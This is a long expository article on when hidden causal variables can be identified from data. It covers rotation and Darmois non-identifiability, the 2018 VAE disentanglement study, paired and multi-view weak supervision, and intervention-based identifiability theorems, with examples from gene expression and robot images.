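# Assumptions that make causal representations identifiable: weak supervision, interventions, linear mixing and variational autoencoders

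## What is to be recovered, and why observations alone cannot settle it

Causal representation learning is a field of statistics and machine learning that tries to recover hidden, causally related variables from raw measurements such as pixels or gene counts. It grew out of factor analysis, in which a few hidden variables account for many measured ones. The newer field also allows the hidden variables to cause one another and to be related nonlinearly to the measurements. Neural networks fit such relations well, but a good fit does not show that the right variables have been recovered, because very different sets of hidden variables can produce exactly the same measurements.

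### The model

Gene expression gives a concrete case. A sequencing experiment counts RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each of many cells. Genes rarely vary one at a time. Whole groups rise and fall together as parts of a program, such as a response to stress or the preparations for cell division. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat such programs as the causal variables and the counts as their visible trace. Let the vector z hold the activity of each program in a cell, and let x hold the counts. Then

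x = f(z).

The entries of z are the latent variables, and the mixing function f is the unknown map from them to the measurements x. Only x is observed, so both z and f must be inferred from it. Pictures of cells also fit this form, where x is the pixels and z is features such as the cell's shape. Real measurements add noise, so x = f(z) + noise. The noise makes the answer less precise, and both z and f must still be inferred from x alone.

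The equation already includes the assumption that different values of z give different values of x, without which no method could recover z. Uhler and Zhang (2025), in *Causal Structure and Representation Learning with Biomedical Applications*, give a medical example where this assumption fails. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL. Lowering LDL reduces the risk of heart disease, but lowering HDL does not. No method can recover the two levels from the total alone.

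What makes z causal is a second set of equations. A structural causal model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own,

zᵢ = hᵢ(causes of zᵢ, εᵢ),

and in the standard version the noise terms are independent of one another. The latent causal graph has an arrow from one latent variable to another when the first appears in the second's equation, and the arrows never form a loop. For illustration, suppose a stress program z₁ suppresses a division program z₂, which in turn raises a protein-making program z₃:

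z₁ = ε₁, z₂ = −0.8z₁ + ε₂, z₃ = 0.5z₂ + ε₃,

with every noise term of variance 1. The graph is z₁ → z₂ → z₃.

An intervention changes some of these equations from outside. A soft intervention alters how a variable depends on its causes, without necessarily removing the dependence. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its causes but leaves it random. A do-intervention is a perfect intervention that sets the variable to a fixed value. Many papers call perfect interventions "hard", but in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) reserve the word for do-interventions. Comparing two theorems therefore requires checking how the interventions are defined rather than relying on the label.

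Here is what each kind does to the example when it hits z₂.

| Intervention on z₂ | New equation for z₂ | Covariance of z₁ and z₃ | Variance of z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | z₂ = −0.8z₁ + ε₂ | −0.40 | 1.41 |
| Soft | z₂ = −0.3z₁ + ε₂ | −0.15 | 1.27 |
| Perfect | z₂ = ε₂ | 0 | 1.25 |
| Do | z₂ = 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The variance of z₃ moves from row to row, but the equation for z₃ is the same in all of them. It responds only because its input has changed. This is the principle of independent mechanisms: an intervention changes the mechanism it targets and leaves the others alone. In terms of probabilities, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable,

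p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂),

and an intervention on z₂ replaces the middle factor and nothing else. Much of what interventions can reveal about latent variables rests on this. If every mechanism could shift whenever one did, a second dataset would add new unknowns as fast as it added information.

An environment is a dataset collected under one fixed condition. In Perturb-Seq experiments, which combine CRISPR edits with single-cell sequencing, the untreated cells form one environment and the cells with a given edit form another. A single-node intervention changes the mechanism of exactly one latent variable. Treating an edit as a single-node intervention is a biological assumption that can be wrong. The experimenter knows which gene the edit targets, but not which latent program it acts on, or whether it acts on only one, because the programs are unknown.

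### Grades of recovery

A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions together determine it. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define this formally: a model is identifiable if any two parameter values that give the same distribution over the observations are equal. In their example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and printing "heads" if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1 with σ = 2 and μ = 3 with σ = 6 both give heads about 69% of the time. More tosses would give a better estimate of the ratio, but neither more tosses nor a better algorithm could determine μ, because the model allows many values of μ for the same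 ratio.

For latent variables, strict identifiability asks too much. Nobody minds if the stress program comes out as number 2 instead of number 1, or in different units. Theorems therefore promise recovery up to a stated ambiguity, and there is a simple way to keep track of it. Take any invertible map a on the latent space. Then

x = f(z) = f(a⁻¹(a(z))),

so the variables a(z), paired with the mixing function f∘a⁻¹ (undo a, then apply f), produce the very same x. With no restriction on f or on the distribution of z, every such map gives a rival account of the data. Assumptions strike maps off the list. Moran and Aragam, following earlier work, call what remains the indeterminacy set, and the usual grades of recovery are descriptions of that set.

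| Grade | What a learned coordinate is | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | One true variable, in unknown order and units | Comparing sizes of change; linear effects, once units are chosen |
| Element-wise | An invertible function of one true variable, in unknown order | Manipulating one variable at a time; independence tests; searching for the graph |
| Block | Part of an invertible function of one group of variables | Holding a group fixed, or predicting from it alone |
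| Affine | A linear mixture of all the true variables, plus a constant | Linear prediction; a starting point for linear methods |

With nonlinear mixing, the usual target is element-wise recovery, meaning that each variable is recovered up to an invertible function of it. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* why more cannot be recovered from independence alone. If two variables are independent, so are any functions of each taken separately, so a test of independence cannot distinguish a variable from its cube. These functions need not preserve distances, so a cell that scores 4 on a learned stress coordinate need not be twice as stressed as a cell that scores 2. They do preserve conditional independence between variables, which is all that many graph-learning methods need.

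Block recovery separates groups of variables from one another but does not separate the variables within a group. It might separate everything about the object in a photograph from everything about the background without identifying which learned coordinate is the object's size. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as weaker than element-wise recovery but often more realistic. Block recovery is enough for a classifier that should ignore backgrounds, but a biologist cannot use it to learn whether stress suppresses division if both programs are in the same block.

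Affine recovery comes last in the table because no single coordinate is meaningful on its own, although it and block recovery cannot strictly be ranked. Block recovery keeps groups of variables separate but may distort each group nonlinearly, whereas affine recovery mixes all the variables without nonlinear distortion. Affine recovery is more useful to theorists than its position suggests, because it reduces a nonlinear problem to a linear one.

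Even the strongest grade of identifiability does not establish what a variable represents. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Its factors are well defined, but often nobody can say what they represent.

### The variables and their graph are separate targets

Suppose z₁ and z₂ have been measured exactly in unlimited cells, and they are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.6. The models z₂ = 0.6z₁ + e and z₁ = 0.6z₂ + e, each with noise variance 0.64, both fit. They give the same means, variances and correlation, which fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so even perfect measurements of the variables leave the direction of the arrow unknown. With more variables, conditional independences may settle the direction of some arrows, but in general observations narrow the graph only to a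 Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independence statements. An intervention can provide the missing information. If an experimenter shifts z₂ and the distribution of z₁ does not change, z₂ is not a cause of z₁.

Knowing the graph does not determine the variables either, because infinitely many wrong variables fit the correct graph. Suppose we know that the graph is z₁ → z₂, and we replace z₂ with z₂ + z₁. The new variable satisfies an equation of the same form, with coefficient 1.6 instead of 0.6, and the graph is still a single arrow from the first variable to the second. But the second variable now represents a blend of both programs.

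A claim that a method "recovers the causal representation" should specify whether it recovers the variables, their graph, or both. The main theorem of *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022), for instance, establishes recovery of both the variables, up to relabelling and element-wise maps, and their graph from pairs of measurements taken before and after an intervention. Other results establish only one. Moran and Aragam remark that the variables take priority in typical applications, since few people care about the arrows between quantities they cannot interpret.

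### Two Gaussians and a turn of 45 degrees

The failure is easiest to see with no causal arrows at all. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and define

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁, which is zero. Since they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. So w₁ and w₂ are independent standard Gaussians, as z₁ and z₂ were.

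The density shows why. For two independent standard Gaussians it is

p(z) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

and it depends only on the distance from the origin, which a turn leaves alone. A cell with activities (1, 1) has density 0.059. In the turned coordinates the same cell sits at (1.41, 0), again with density 0.059. Because this holds for every cell, the two accounts give every possible dataset the same likelihood, whether it has a hundred cells or a hundred million. Any other angle would do as well.

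The difference between the two accounts matters to anyone who wants to act on them. In the original account, both programs are moderately raised in this cell, whereas in the turned account one is strongly raised and the other is at its average. A researcher who trusts the turned account and raises w₁ by one unit actually raises both z₁ and z₂ by 0.71. Each turned coordinate also has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each true one, so recovery measured by correlation can look respectable even when the two programs are not separated at all.

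Factor analysts have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. The classical solution is to assume that the variables are not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The coordinates of points in the diamond are dependent, because when the first is near its extreme, the second can take only a narrow range of values. If the mixing is linear and the true variables are independent, independent component analysis (ICA) can therefore look for the directions along which the data separate into independent parts. Gresele and colleagues state that ICA recovers the variables up to permutation and scaling, provided at most one of them is Gaussian.

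### The general nonlinear case

The same approach does not work for nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent components, and they showed how to construct families of them.

The construction goes back to Georges Darmois in the early 1950s and needs nothing beyond percentiles. Take two continuous measurements, say the expression levels of two genes. Replace the first by its percentile among all cells. Replace the second by its percentile among only those cells that share the same first value:

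y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Within any such group, percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distribution of y₂ is therefore the same whatever y₁ is, so the two are independent. Swapping the order of the genes gives a different independent pair. So does starting from some curved combination of the two genes, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out. Almost anything can serve as the first component, because the same procedure always produces a second one independent of it. Choosing non-Gaussian distributions does not help, because one can stretch each coordinate separately afterwards to give it whatever distribution is required.

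A later version of the result has a proof that disguises the true variables directly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, start from two or more independent latent variables with a density. They prove that there are infinitely many invertible maps a such that a(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of a(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. "Disentangled" was the field's word for a representation in which each coordinate tracks one true factor, and these maps produce the opposite. The proof has four steps:

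1. Replace each variable by its own percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 work on one coordinate at a time. Only step 3 mixes the coordinates, and the Gaussian's symmetry makes the mixing undetectable from the observations. Infinitely many matrices work in step 3, so infinitely many mixed representations fit the observations equally well.

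Suppose the two true variables are independent and uniform, a case in which linear ICA succeeds, and a cell has the values (0.84, 0.84). Its Gaussian values are roughly (1, 1), the 45-degree turn sends them to (1.41, 0), and converting back gives (0.92, 0.50). If only the first true variable falls, from 0.84 to 0.50, the disguised cell moves from (0.92, 0.50) to about (0.76, 0.76), so both of its coordinates change. Yet over many cells, the disguised variables fill the unit square just as evenly as the true ones. A linear rotation would turn the square into a diamond, but this map is nonlinear and keeps every cell inside the square.

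Locatello and colleagues proved this for independent variables and expected it to extend to dependent ones. The dependent case is the one that matters for causal representation learning, because latent variables that cause one another are dependent. Gresele and colleagues note that the percentile recipe returns independent components even when the true sources were dependent. They conclude that no fixed prior on the latent variables is enough to identify them when the observations are independent and identically distributed.

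The argument also applies within a causal model. Suppose each latent variable is an invertible function of its own noise once its causes are fixed, so that z = H(ε) with H invertible. Apply a disguise a to the noise terms and set z′ = H(a(ε)). The disguised noise has the same distribution as the original, so z′ obeys the same equations, with the same coefficients and graph. A suitably altered mixing function then maps z′ to the same x. Knowing the whole causal model in advance is therefore not enough to identify its variables from observations alone.

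Recovery may still be possible, because these theorems cover all smooth invertible mixing functions, and those found in nature may belong to a much smaller class. The theorems rule out methods that use neither such a restriction nor extra information. A paper that reports success from plain observations has therefore relied on some assumption about f or z, perhaps one built into the network's architecture, and the reader has to identify that assumption.

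### The variational autoencoder and the 2018 experiment

The tool most people used for this task was, and largely still is, the variational autoencoder (VAE). It has a decoder, a neural network that plays the part of f and turns a latent vector z into a distribution over measurements, p(x | z). It has a prior p(z), the assumed distribution of the latent variables, which in the plain version is a standard Gaussian. And it has an encoder, a second network that runs the other way: given x, it outputs the mean and variances of a Gaussian q(z | x), an approximate answer to the question of which z produced this x. Ideally one would choose the networks to maximise the likelihood log p(x), but that requires averaging over every possible z. Training instead maximises a quantity that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

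log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The average E is over draws of z from the encoder. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x. The second penalises the encoder's output distribution for differing from the prior, with the difference measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

With a standard Gaussian prior, this model has the full factor-rotation problem, as Hyvärinen and colleagues observe. If the latent space is rotated and the decoder reverses the rotation, the likelihood does not change. The variational bound may change a little, because the usual encoder treats the coordinates as uncorrelated and its output may not fit that form after rotation. Training a VAE can therefore favor some axes over others, but these are not guaranteed to be the true ones.

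By 2018 researchers had proposed several modified VAEs meant to find the true factors in images without labels, mostly by encouraging the learned coordinates to be independent. The β-VAE multiplies the VAE's penalty term by a number larger than one. The FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE add a direct penalty on dependence between coordinates. Two versions of the DIP-VAE push the covariance of the coordinates towards the identity matrix, and the AnnealedVAE gradually increases how much information the latent code can carry. By the theorem above, independence cannot identify the true factors. The methods might still have worked if the networks happened to suit the images, but this was an open question.

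Locatello and colleagues tested all six methods on seven image datasets in which the true factors, such as an object's shape and position, were known. They gave every method the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions, tried six penalty strengths for each, and repeated every setting with 50 random seeds. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of disentanglement.

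The choice of method explained, on average, only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, which users have no principled way to choose. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

This would be tolerable if one could spot the good runs, but the researchers found no way to do so without the true factors. Quantities one can compute without labels, such as reconstruction error or the ELBO, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Nor did good settings carry over well from one dataset to another. The researchers picked a setting by its score and then compared it with a randomly chosen model:

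| Where the chosen setting was tried | How often it matched or beat a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same dataset and measure, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, random measure | 62.6% |
| Random other dataset, same measure | 59.3% |
| Random other dataset, random measure | 54.9% |

The last row is the one closest to a user's real position, and it is barely better than tossing a coin.

Stronger penalties generally made randomly sampled codes less correlated, as people assumed, but the encoder's means, which users normally take as the representation, generally became more correlated. Only one version of the DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations among the means directly, kept those correlations low throughout.

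The experiment was limited to simple images and to six penalty strengths fixed in advance, and a method might have done better with other strengths. The researchers also found no sign that higher disentanglement scores let later classifiers learn from fewer examples. They acknowledged that this is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because none of the models achieved it reliably. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures are not always consistent in what counts as disentangled.

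Few theorists still propose independence alone as a way to recover the true factors. Moran and Aragam describe a shift after these results towards definitions based on identifiability, and later towards latent variables that depend on one another. When a paper shows one well-separated representation, it is still worth asking how many random seeds were tried and whether choosing among them required knowing the true factors.

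### Two ways out

Moran and Aragam suggest either restricting the form of the model or getting richer data from different environments. Both remedies rule out alternative maps that would otherwise fit the data.

In the example of the square and the diamond, restricting the mixing to be linear rules out the bending that hid the diamond, so the wrong axes give dependent variables. Other restrictions limit which latent variables can affect which measurements. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) cites an older result of this type for linear, non-Gaussian models. If every measurement has exactly one latent cause, observations alone determine the latent graph up to its Markov equivalence class. Restrictions are attractive because they need no new experiments, but they can be unrealistic. For example, a gene that takes part in two programs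 violates the one-cause condition.

Data from a second environment can resolve the rotation ambiguity in the example of two independent standard Gaussians. Suppose that in this environment an intervention raises the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4 and leaves z₂ unchanged. In the true coordinates, the variances are now 4 and 1, and the covariance is still zero. In the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, both variances have risen to 2.5 and the covariance has gone from 0 to −1.5, so the intervention would have had to change both variables and make them dependent. If the experimenter is entitled to assume that the intervention changed a single mechanism, comparing the two environments rules out this rotation and every other one that does more than reorder the axes or flip their signs, which neither environment could do alone.

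This approach requires an extra experiment and an assumption about what the experiment changed. In some settings, the extra data can instead be two measurements of the same case, before and after a change, or an auxiliary variable, which is an observed label or time stamp that shifts the distribution of the latent variables. In each case, an incorrect model can fit the data only if it reproduces several distributions at once, or a whole joint distribution of pairs, instead of a single distribution.

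A user often needs both linear mixing and interventions. When latent variables cause one another, they are no longer independent, as linear ICA requires, and linear mixing alone no longer identifies them. Moran and Aragam cite a 2023 proof by Squires and colleagues that, even with linear mixing, recovering the latent graph in general requires at least one intervention on every latent variable.

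## Using pairs of observations that share most of their causes

Two photographs of a robot arm taken a moment apart share most of their causes. One joint may have turned while the other joints, the objects and the lighting stayed the same. Such a pair can rule out wrong variables that would fit each photograph on its own. The reason is easiest to see when the variables are independent and do not cause one another.

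### What a pair rules out

In the example of two independent Gaussian programs, rotating the axes by 45 degrees did not change the distribution of single cells. Suppose we observe the cell (1, 1) again after z₁ alone has risen to 3. In the rotated coordinates, the cell moves from (1.41, 0) to (2.83, −1.41), so both coordinates change. An analyst who knows that each pair differs in only one factor can therefore reject the rotated axes. The curved transformation from the 2018 impossibility theorem can be rejected for the same reason, because lowering one true variable changed both transformed variables.

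Suppose each pair differs in just one true factor, and also in just one coordinate of a rival set related to the true factors by a smooth invertible map. When one true factor changes slightly, only one rival coordinate can respond. Because the response varies smoothly and is never zero, the same coordinate must respond at every value of the factors. Repeating this for each factor shows that every rival coordinate depends on a single true factor, which is element-wise recovery. Each factor must sometimes change alone, but the shape of its distribution hardly matters.

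In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved an identifiability result that allows several factors to change at once. Their model draws independent factors for the first image, keeps a random subset of them, redraws the other k, and renders the second image with the same mixing function. The analyst has to know k but not which factors changed. The factors must have continuous, identical distributions, and the mixing function must be smooth and invertible. For every factor, there must also be some chance that two randomly drawn shared subsets have only that factor in common. For example, with three factors and one change per pair, the shared subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3} have only factor 2 in common.

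Taken literally, the overlap condition requires many factors to change in each pair. Two shared subsets out of d factors have at least d − 2k members in common, so k must be at least (d − 1)/2. With ten factors, that means five or more changes per pair, but fewer changes worked better in the paper's experiments. The nudging argument covers pairs with a single change, so the problem is in how the theorem is stated, not in the idea.

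### Guessing which factors stayed the same

In practice nobody tells the analyst k either. The paper's main method, the Ada-GVAE (adaptive group VAE), guesses the shared coordinates afresh for every pair during training:

1. Encode both images, which gives two Gaussians for each latent coordinate.
2. Compute δᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians for coordinate i.
3. Set a cut-off halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, τ = ½(max δ + min δ), and treat every coordinate below it as shared.
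4. Give each shared coordinate a single Gaussian, with the average of the two means and the average of the two variances, and decode both images.

If the divergences are 0.02, 3.10, 0.05 and 0.04, the cut-off is 1.56 and only the second coordinate counts as changed. Averaging gives both images the same distribution for each shared coordinate, so any difference between the images has to be encoded in the remaining coordinates.

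The rule depends on at least one factor staying the same, and it can miss small changes. Suppose two factors changed, with divergences of 5.0 and 1.2, and the rest have divergence zero. The cut-off is then 2.5, so the smaller change counts as no change. It therefore seems too strong to say, as Locatello and colleagues do, that the rule always gives the right k once the encoder separates the factors.

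The method still did well in experiments. The researchers built pairs from five image datasets with known factors, one of them showing a real robot, and trained 6,000 models on these pairs. They compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models of the kinds that had proved unreliable in the 2018 experiment. The adaptive methods consistently scored higher, even when the number of changed factors varied unpredictably from pair to pair. They were competitive even with unsupervised models that the researchers had selected using the true factors.

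More usefully, reconstruction error on the pairs, which can be computed without labels, was a workable guide for choosing among runs, a task at which the unsupervised methods had failed. Models with lower error generally supported more accurate classifiers, even when the training and test images had different biases, such as only red objects in training.

The team also tested what happens when the analyst knows something about the change. Naming the changed factor generally helped on the robot images if it was the only one that changed. If other factors had changed too, the older GVAE, which assumes that only the named factor changed, performed worse, and the harm was greater on datasets with more factors. An analyst with incomplete records of what changed may therefore get better results by letting the method estimate it.

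### What each kind of label guarantees

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what an analyst gains from knowing exactly which factor a pair shares. They split the usual goal into two properties. A learned coordinate is *consistent* with size if holding it fixed holds the object's size fixed, whatever the other coordinates do. It is *restricted* to size if changing it alone changes nothing but size. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a learned model generates

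size = Z₁, colour = Z₁ + Z₂.

Holding Z₁ fixed keeps the size fixed, so Z₁ is consistent with size. But raising Z₁ also changes the colour, so Z₁ is not restricted to size.

The guarantees apply when a model reproduces the joint distribution of the data and the extra information:

| What the analyst has for one factor | What it guarantees for the matching coordinate |
|---|---|
| Its value, as a label on each image | Consistency |
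| Pairs known to agree on it | Consistency |
| Pairs ranked by it, such as "the first object is larger" | Consistency |
| Pairs that differ in it and nothing else | Restrictiveness |

The first row shows that labelling a factor does not guarantee a coordinate that changes only that factor. If only size has labels, the two-line model above fits them exactly, but changing its size coordinate also changes the colour.

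Combining supervision across factors can guarantee both consistency and restrictiveness. If every coordinate is consistent with its own factor, then changing Z₁ can change only the first factor. Consistency for every factor therefore implies restrictiveness for every factor, and the converse also holds. Consistency for the overlapping groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} also implies consistency for factor 2 alone. When Shu and colleagues trained models with a full set of pairs for every factor, separation scores were high across five datasets.

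Their experiments also suggest why people had overrated partial labels. Across 864 models, each trained to achieve one property for one factor, the two properties were strongly correlated. The labels did not guarantee this correlation, so the networks' biases must have produced it. A researcher who labels one factor and sees it cleanly separated may therefore be crediting the labels for a separation that came from the architecture.

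### Several views of the same system

The two observations in a pair can come from different instruments. For example, a robot's camera and its touch sensors respond to overlapping sets of causes through entirely different mixing functions. Multi-view methods train one encoder per instrument so that the codes agree and keep as much information as possible. Requiring agreement excludes anything that only one instrument registers, because a code that depended on it could not always match the other code. Requiring information rules out trivial solutions, such as two encoders that agree because they always output zero.

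Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues showed in 2021 that training for agreement between two views recovers the shared variables as a block when the views are an image and an altered copy of it. In 2023 Dingling Yao, Danru Xu and colleagues extended this to many views, each of which depends on only some of the variables. Each group of views yields a block containing the variables that all its members share. If three instruments respond to {z₁, z₂}, {z₂, z₃} and {z₁, z₃}, each pair shares one variable, so each pair's block is a single variable. The shared variables may cause one another, because agreement between views does not require them to be independent. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) bring these results under one theorem in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*.

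The training does not by itself identify the variables that differ between views. If z₁ is shared and z₂ is not, the codes (z₁, z₂) and (z₁, z₂ − z₁) satisfy the training objective equally well, because it constrains only the first coordinate. Yao and colleagues show that the variables that differ can be recovered as a block if they are independent of the shared ones and the encoder loses no information. That independence will often fail when the variables are causally related.

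To identify the changed variables, a 2022 method by Kartik Ahuja, Jason Hartford and Yoshua Bengio lets two codes differ by a sparse shift instead of forcing them to agree. It learns the shift along with the encoder. If the shifts are sparse enough and reach every variable, the method recovers the variables element-wise, for much the same reason as in the nudging argument.

### When the variables cause one another

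That argument assumes that changing one variable leaves all the others unchanged. The assumption fails for a stress program that suppresses cell division, because intervening on stress changes both, although the noise stays the same.

In a model with z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = z₁ + e₂, the noise values e = (1, 0.5) give z = (1, 1.5). If we intervene on one variable at a time and keep all other randomness fixed, we can compute the noise values that would have produced the new z under the original equations, using e₁ = z₁ and e₂ = z₂ − z₁.

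| State of the system | Causal variables (z₁, z₂) | Equivalent noise values (e₁, e₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| After setting z₁ to 3 | (3, 3.5) | (3, 0.5) |
| After setting z₂ to −1 | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |

Each intervention changes only one noise value, even though the first changes both causal variables. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, by Johann Brehmer and colleagues, proves that, in general, an intervention changes only the equivalent noise value of its target. In noise coordinates, the pairs look like pairs of independent factors with a single change, so the nudging argument recovers the noise values element by element.

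A model can recover the noise without recovering the causal variables, and the paper's experiments support this. A VAE that assumed independent factors identified the target of the intervention in 96% or more of pairs. Yet on two of the three test systems, it scored only about 0.35 out of 1 for separating the true causal variables. It had probably learned something closer to the noise.

The theorem in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* goes the rest of the way, under these conditions:

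- The latent variables and their noise terms are real numbers, and the two models under comparison have equally many.
- The graph has no loops, the noise terms are independent and can take any real value, and the variables show no independences beyond those the graph implies.
- Given its causes, each variable is a smooth, invertible function of its own noise.
- The mixing function is smooth and invertible, and is the same before and after.
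- Each pair involves one perfect single-node intervention or none. Every variable is the target in some of the pairs, and the analyst does not know which pairs.
- The target gets fresh noise, while every other noise term keeps its value.

Two models that meet these conditions give the same distribution of pairs if and only if their variables and graphs agree up to relabelling and element-wise maps. The implicit latent causal model, introduced in the same paper, is a VAE based on this result.

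The proof compares two models that fit the pairs equally well by analyzing the map φ from the first model's latent variables to the second's. This map generates x with the first model's mixing function, then applies the inverse of the second model's mixing function to x.

1. **Match the interventions.** In the example, a pair of states is a point in four dimensions. If z₁ was the target, e₂ is unchanged, so z₂ − z₁ is the same before and after. If z₂ was the target, z₁ is the same before and after. Each equation defines a three-dimensional surface, and the two surfaces meet only where nothing changed. Applied to both halves of a pair, φ must carry the surfaces of one model onto those of the other. Each target in the first model thus corresponds to one target in the second.
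2. **Separate the variables.** A perfect intervention gives its target a new value that is independent of the old state. This is true in both models, so for every old state, φ must turn one fixed distribution of new values into another fixed distribution. On the real line, only two smooth maps can do that: one matches percentiles in order and the other reverses them. A map that varies smoothly with the old state cannot jump between the two, so it does not depend on the old state at all. Each variable of the second model is therefore a function of one variable of the first.
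3. **Recover the graph.** Intervening on one variable moves another exactly when the first is an ancestor of the second. The variables already match one to one, so their ancestors match as well. A similar independence argument matches the noise terms and then the mechanisms, which distinguish direct causes from remoter ones.

The second step depends on the variables being real-valued. An angle spread evenly around a circle keeps its distribution under any rotation, and the amount of rotation can depend smoothly on another variable. The paper uses this to construct two models with different graphs, one with an arrow and one without, that produce the same distribution of pairs. The theorem does not cover on/off variables either, and the implicit latent causal model had difficulty separating lights that were either on or off.

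### Why the intervention must cut off the causes

Perfect interventions let us recover causal variables from noise values. Suppose an intervention in the example redraws z₂ from a distribution centred on 0. The equivalent noise value is then the new z₂ minus z₁, which centres on −1 when e₁ = 1 and on −4 when e₁ = 4. Adding e₁ removes this dependence and gives e₂ + e₁, which is z₂. An analyst who knows that the intervention cut z₂ off from its causes can therefore find z₂ by working out what to add to the noise to make its new value independent of everything else.

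If the intervention were instead soft and left z₂ = 0.3z₁ plus noise, the equivalent noise values would centre on −0.7 and −2.8. The same procedure would add 0.7e₁ and give z₂ − 0.3z₁, a blend of the two variables. Nothing in the pairs would reveal the mistake. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* gives a general form of this counterexample, in which adding z₁ to z₂ in both z₂'s ordinary mechanism and its mechanism under intervention leaves the pairs unchanged.

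The paper calls this condition arguably its biggest mismatch with real systems. A drug that weakens a gene's response to stress without abolishing it would violate the condition. Experimenters also cannot intervene on some variables at all, because doing so would be unsafe or physically impossible. The theorem does not specify what can still be recovered in such cases, though part of the causal representation may be.

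### Where such pairs can come from

The condition on noise is also demanding, because it makes the pairs counterfactual. They show what the same case would have been like under a different mechanism with all other noise unchanged, which is more than separate experiments can reveal. Suppose the noise in z₂ is symmetric about zero, and z₂ equals its noise when z₁ is positive and minus its noise when z₁ is negative. If each measurement comes from a different cell, z₂ has the same distribution whatever anyone does to z₁, so only a pair would show that reversing the sign of z₁ reverses the sign of z₂.

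In many experiments no such pair can exist. Sequencing the RNA of a single cell normally destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after an edit. Perturb-Seq therefore provides data from different environments but no pairs. Matching similar cells across environments does not help, because their noise values still differ.

Simulators can supply true pairs by reusing their random numbers. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) draws one sequence of random events and replays it for every action it compares. *Do-JEPA* (2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts how a scene develops, on simulated branches that start from the same state and share the same noise. The paper does not claim to identify the underlying mechanism. Whoever writes a simulator usually knows its variables already, so such data seem better suited to training a predictor than to discovering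 unknown causes.

Photographs taken before and after an action approximately share the causes that the action didn't change. If a hand moves one cup on a table, for example, the rest of the table stays as it was. Yao and colleagues object to calling such pairs counterfactual, since both outcomes really happened, and argue that the label makes the assumption sound stronger than it is. Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, use such image pairs to learn a representation of the action itself, and report large gains on unfamiliar scenes. These gains are evidence that the representation is robust, but not that it recovers the scene's variables. The approximation gets worse as the time between photographs grows, because people walk past and the light changes regardless of the action.

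### How much of this depends on causality

Yao and colleagues, whose 2024 paper unified the multi-view results, argue more broadly that most methods for recovering latent variables rely on knowing that some property of a group of variables stays the same across datasets. In paired data, the property is the variables' exact values. Across environments it may be their distribution, and over time it may be the rule by which they change from one moment to the next. The group can be recovered as a block if the encoder preserves that property, keeps all the information about the group, and could not include any other variable without breaking the property. The paper derives 30 existing results as special cases, and its argument does not require the property to have a causal origin.

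To test this, Yao and colleagues used a change that makes no causal sense, which they call a "nintervention". In a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, they redrew z₂ from a new distribution but still generated z₃ from the old value of z₂, so the distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same. They passed the variables through a nonlinear mixing function and trained an autoencoder to keep the distribution of two of its coordinates the same before and after the change. Those two coordinates predicted z₁ and z₃ well, with R² of 0.86 and 0.87 (1 would be perfect), but not z₂, with R² of 0.07. The simulation is small, but it shows that a method designed for interventions can recover variables without one.

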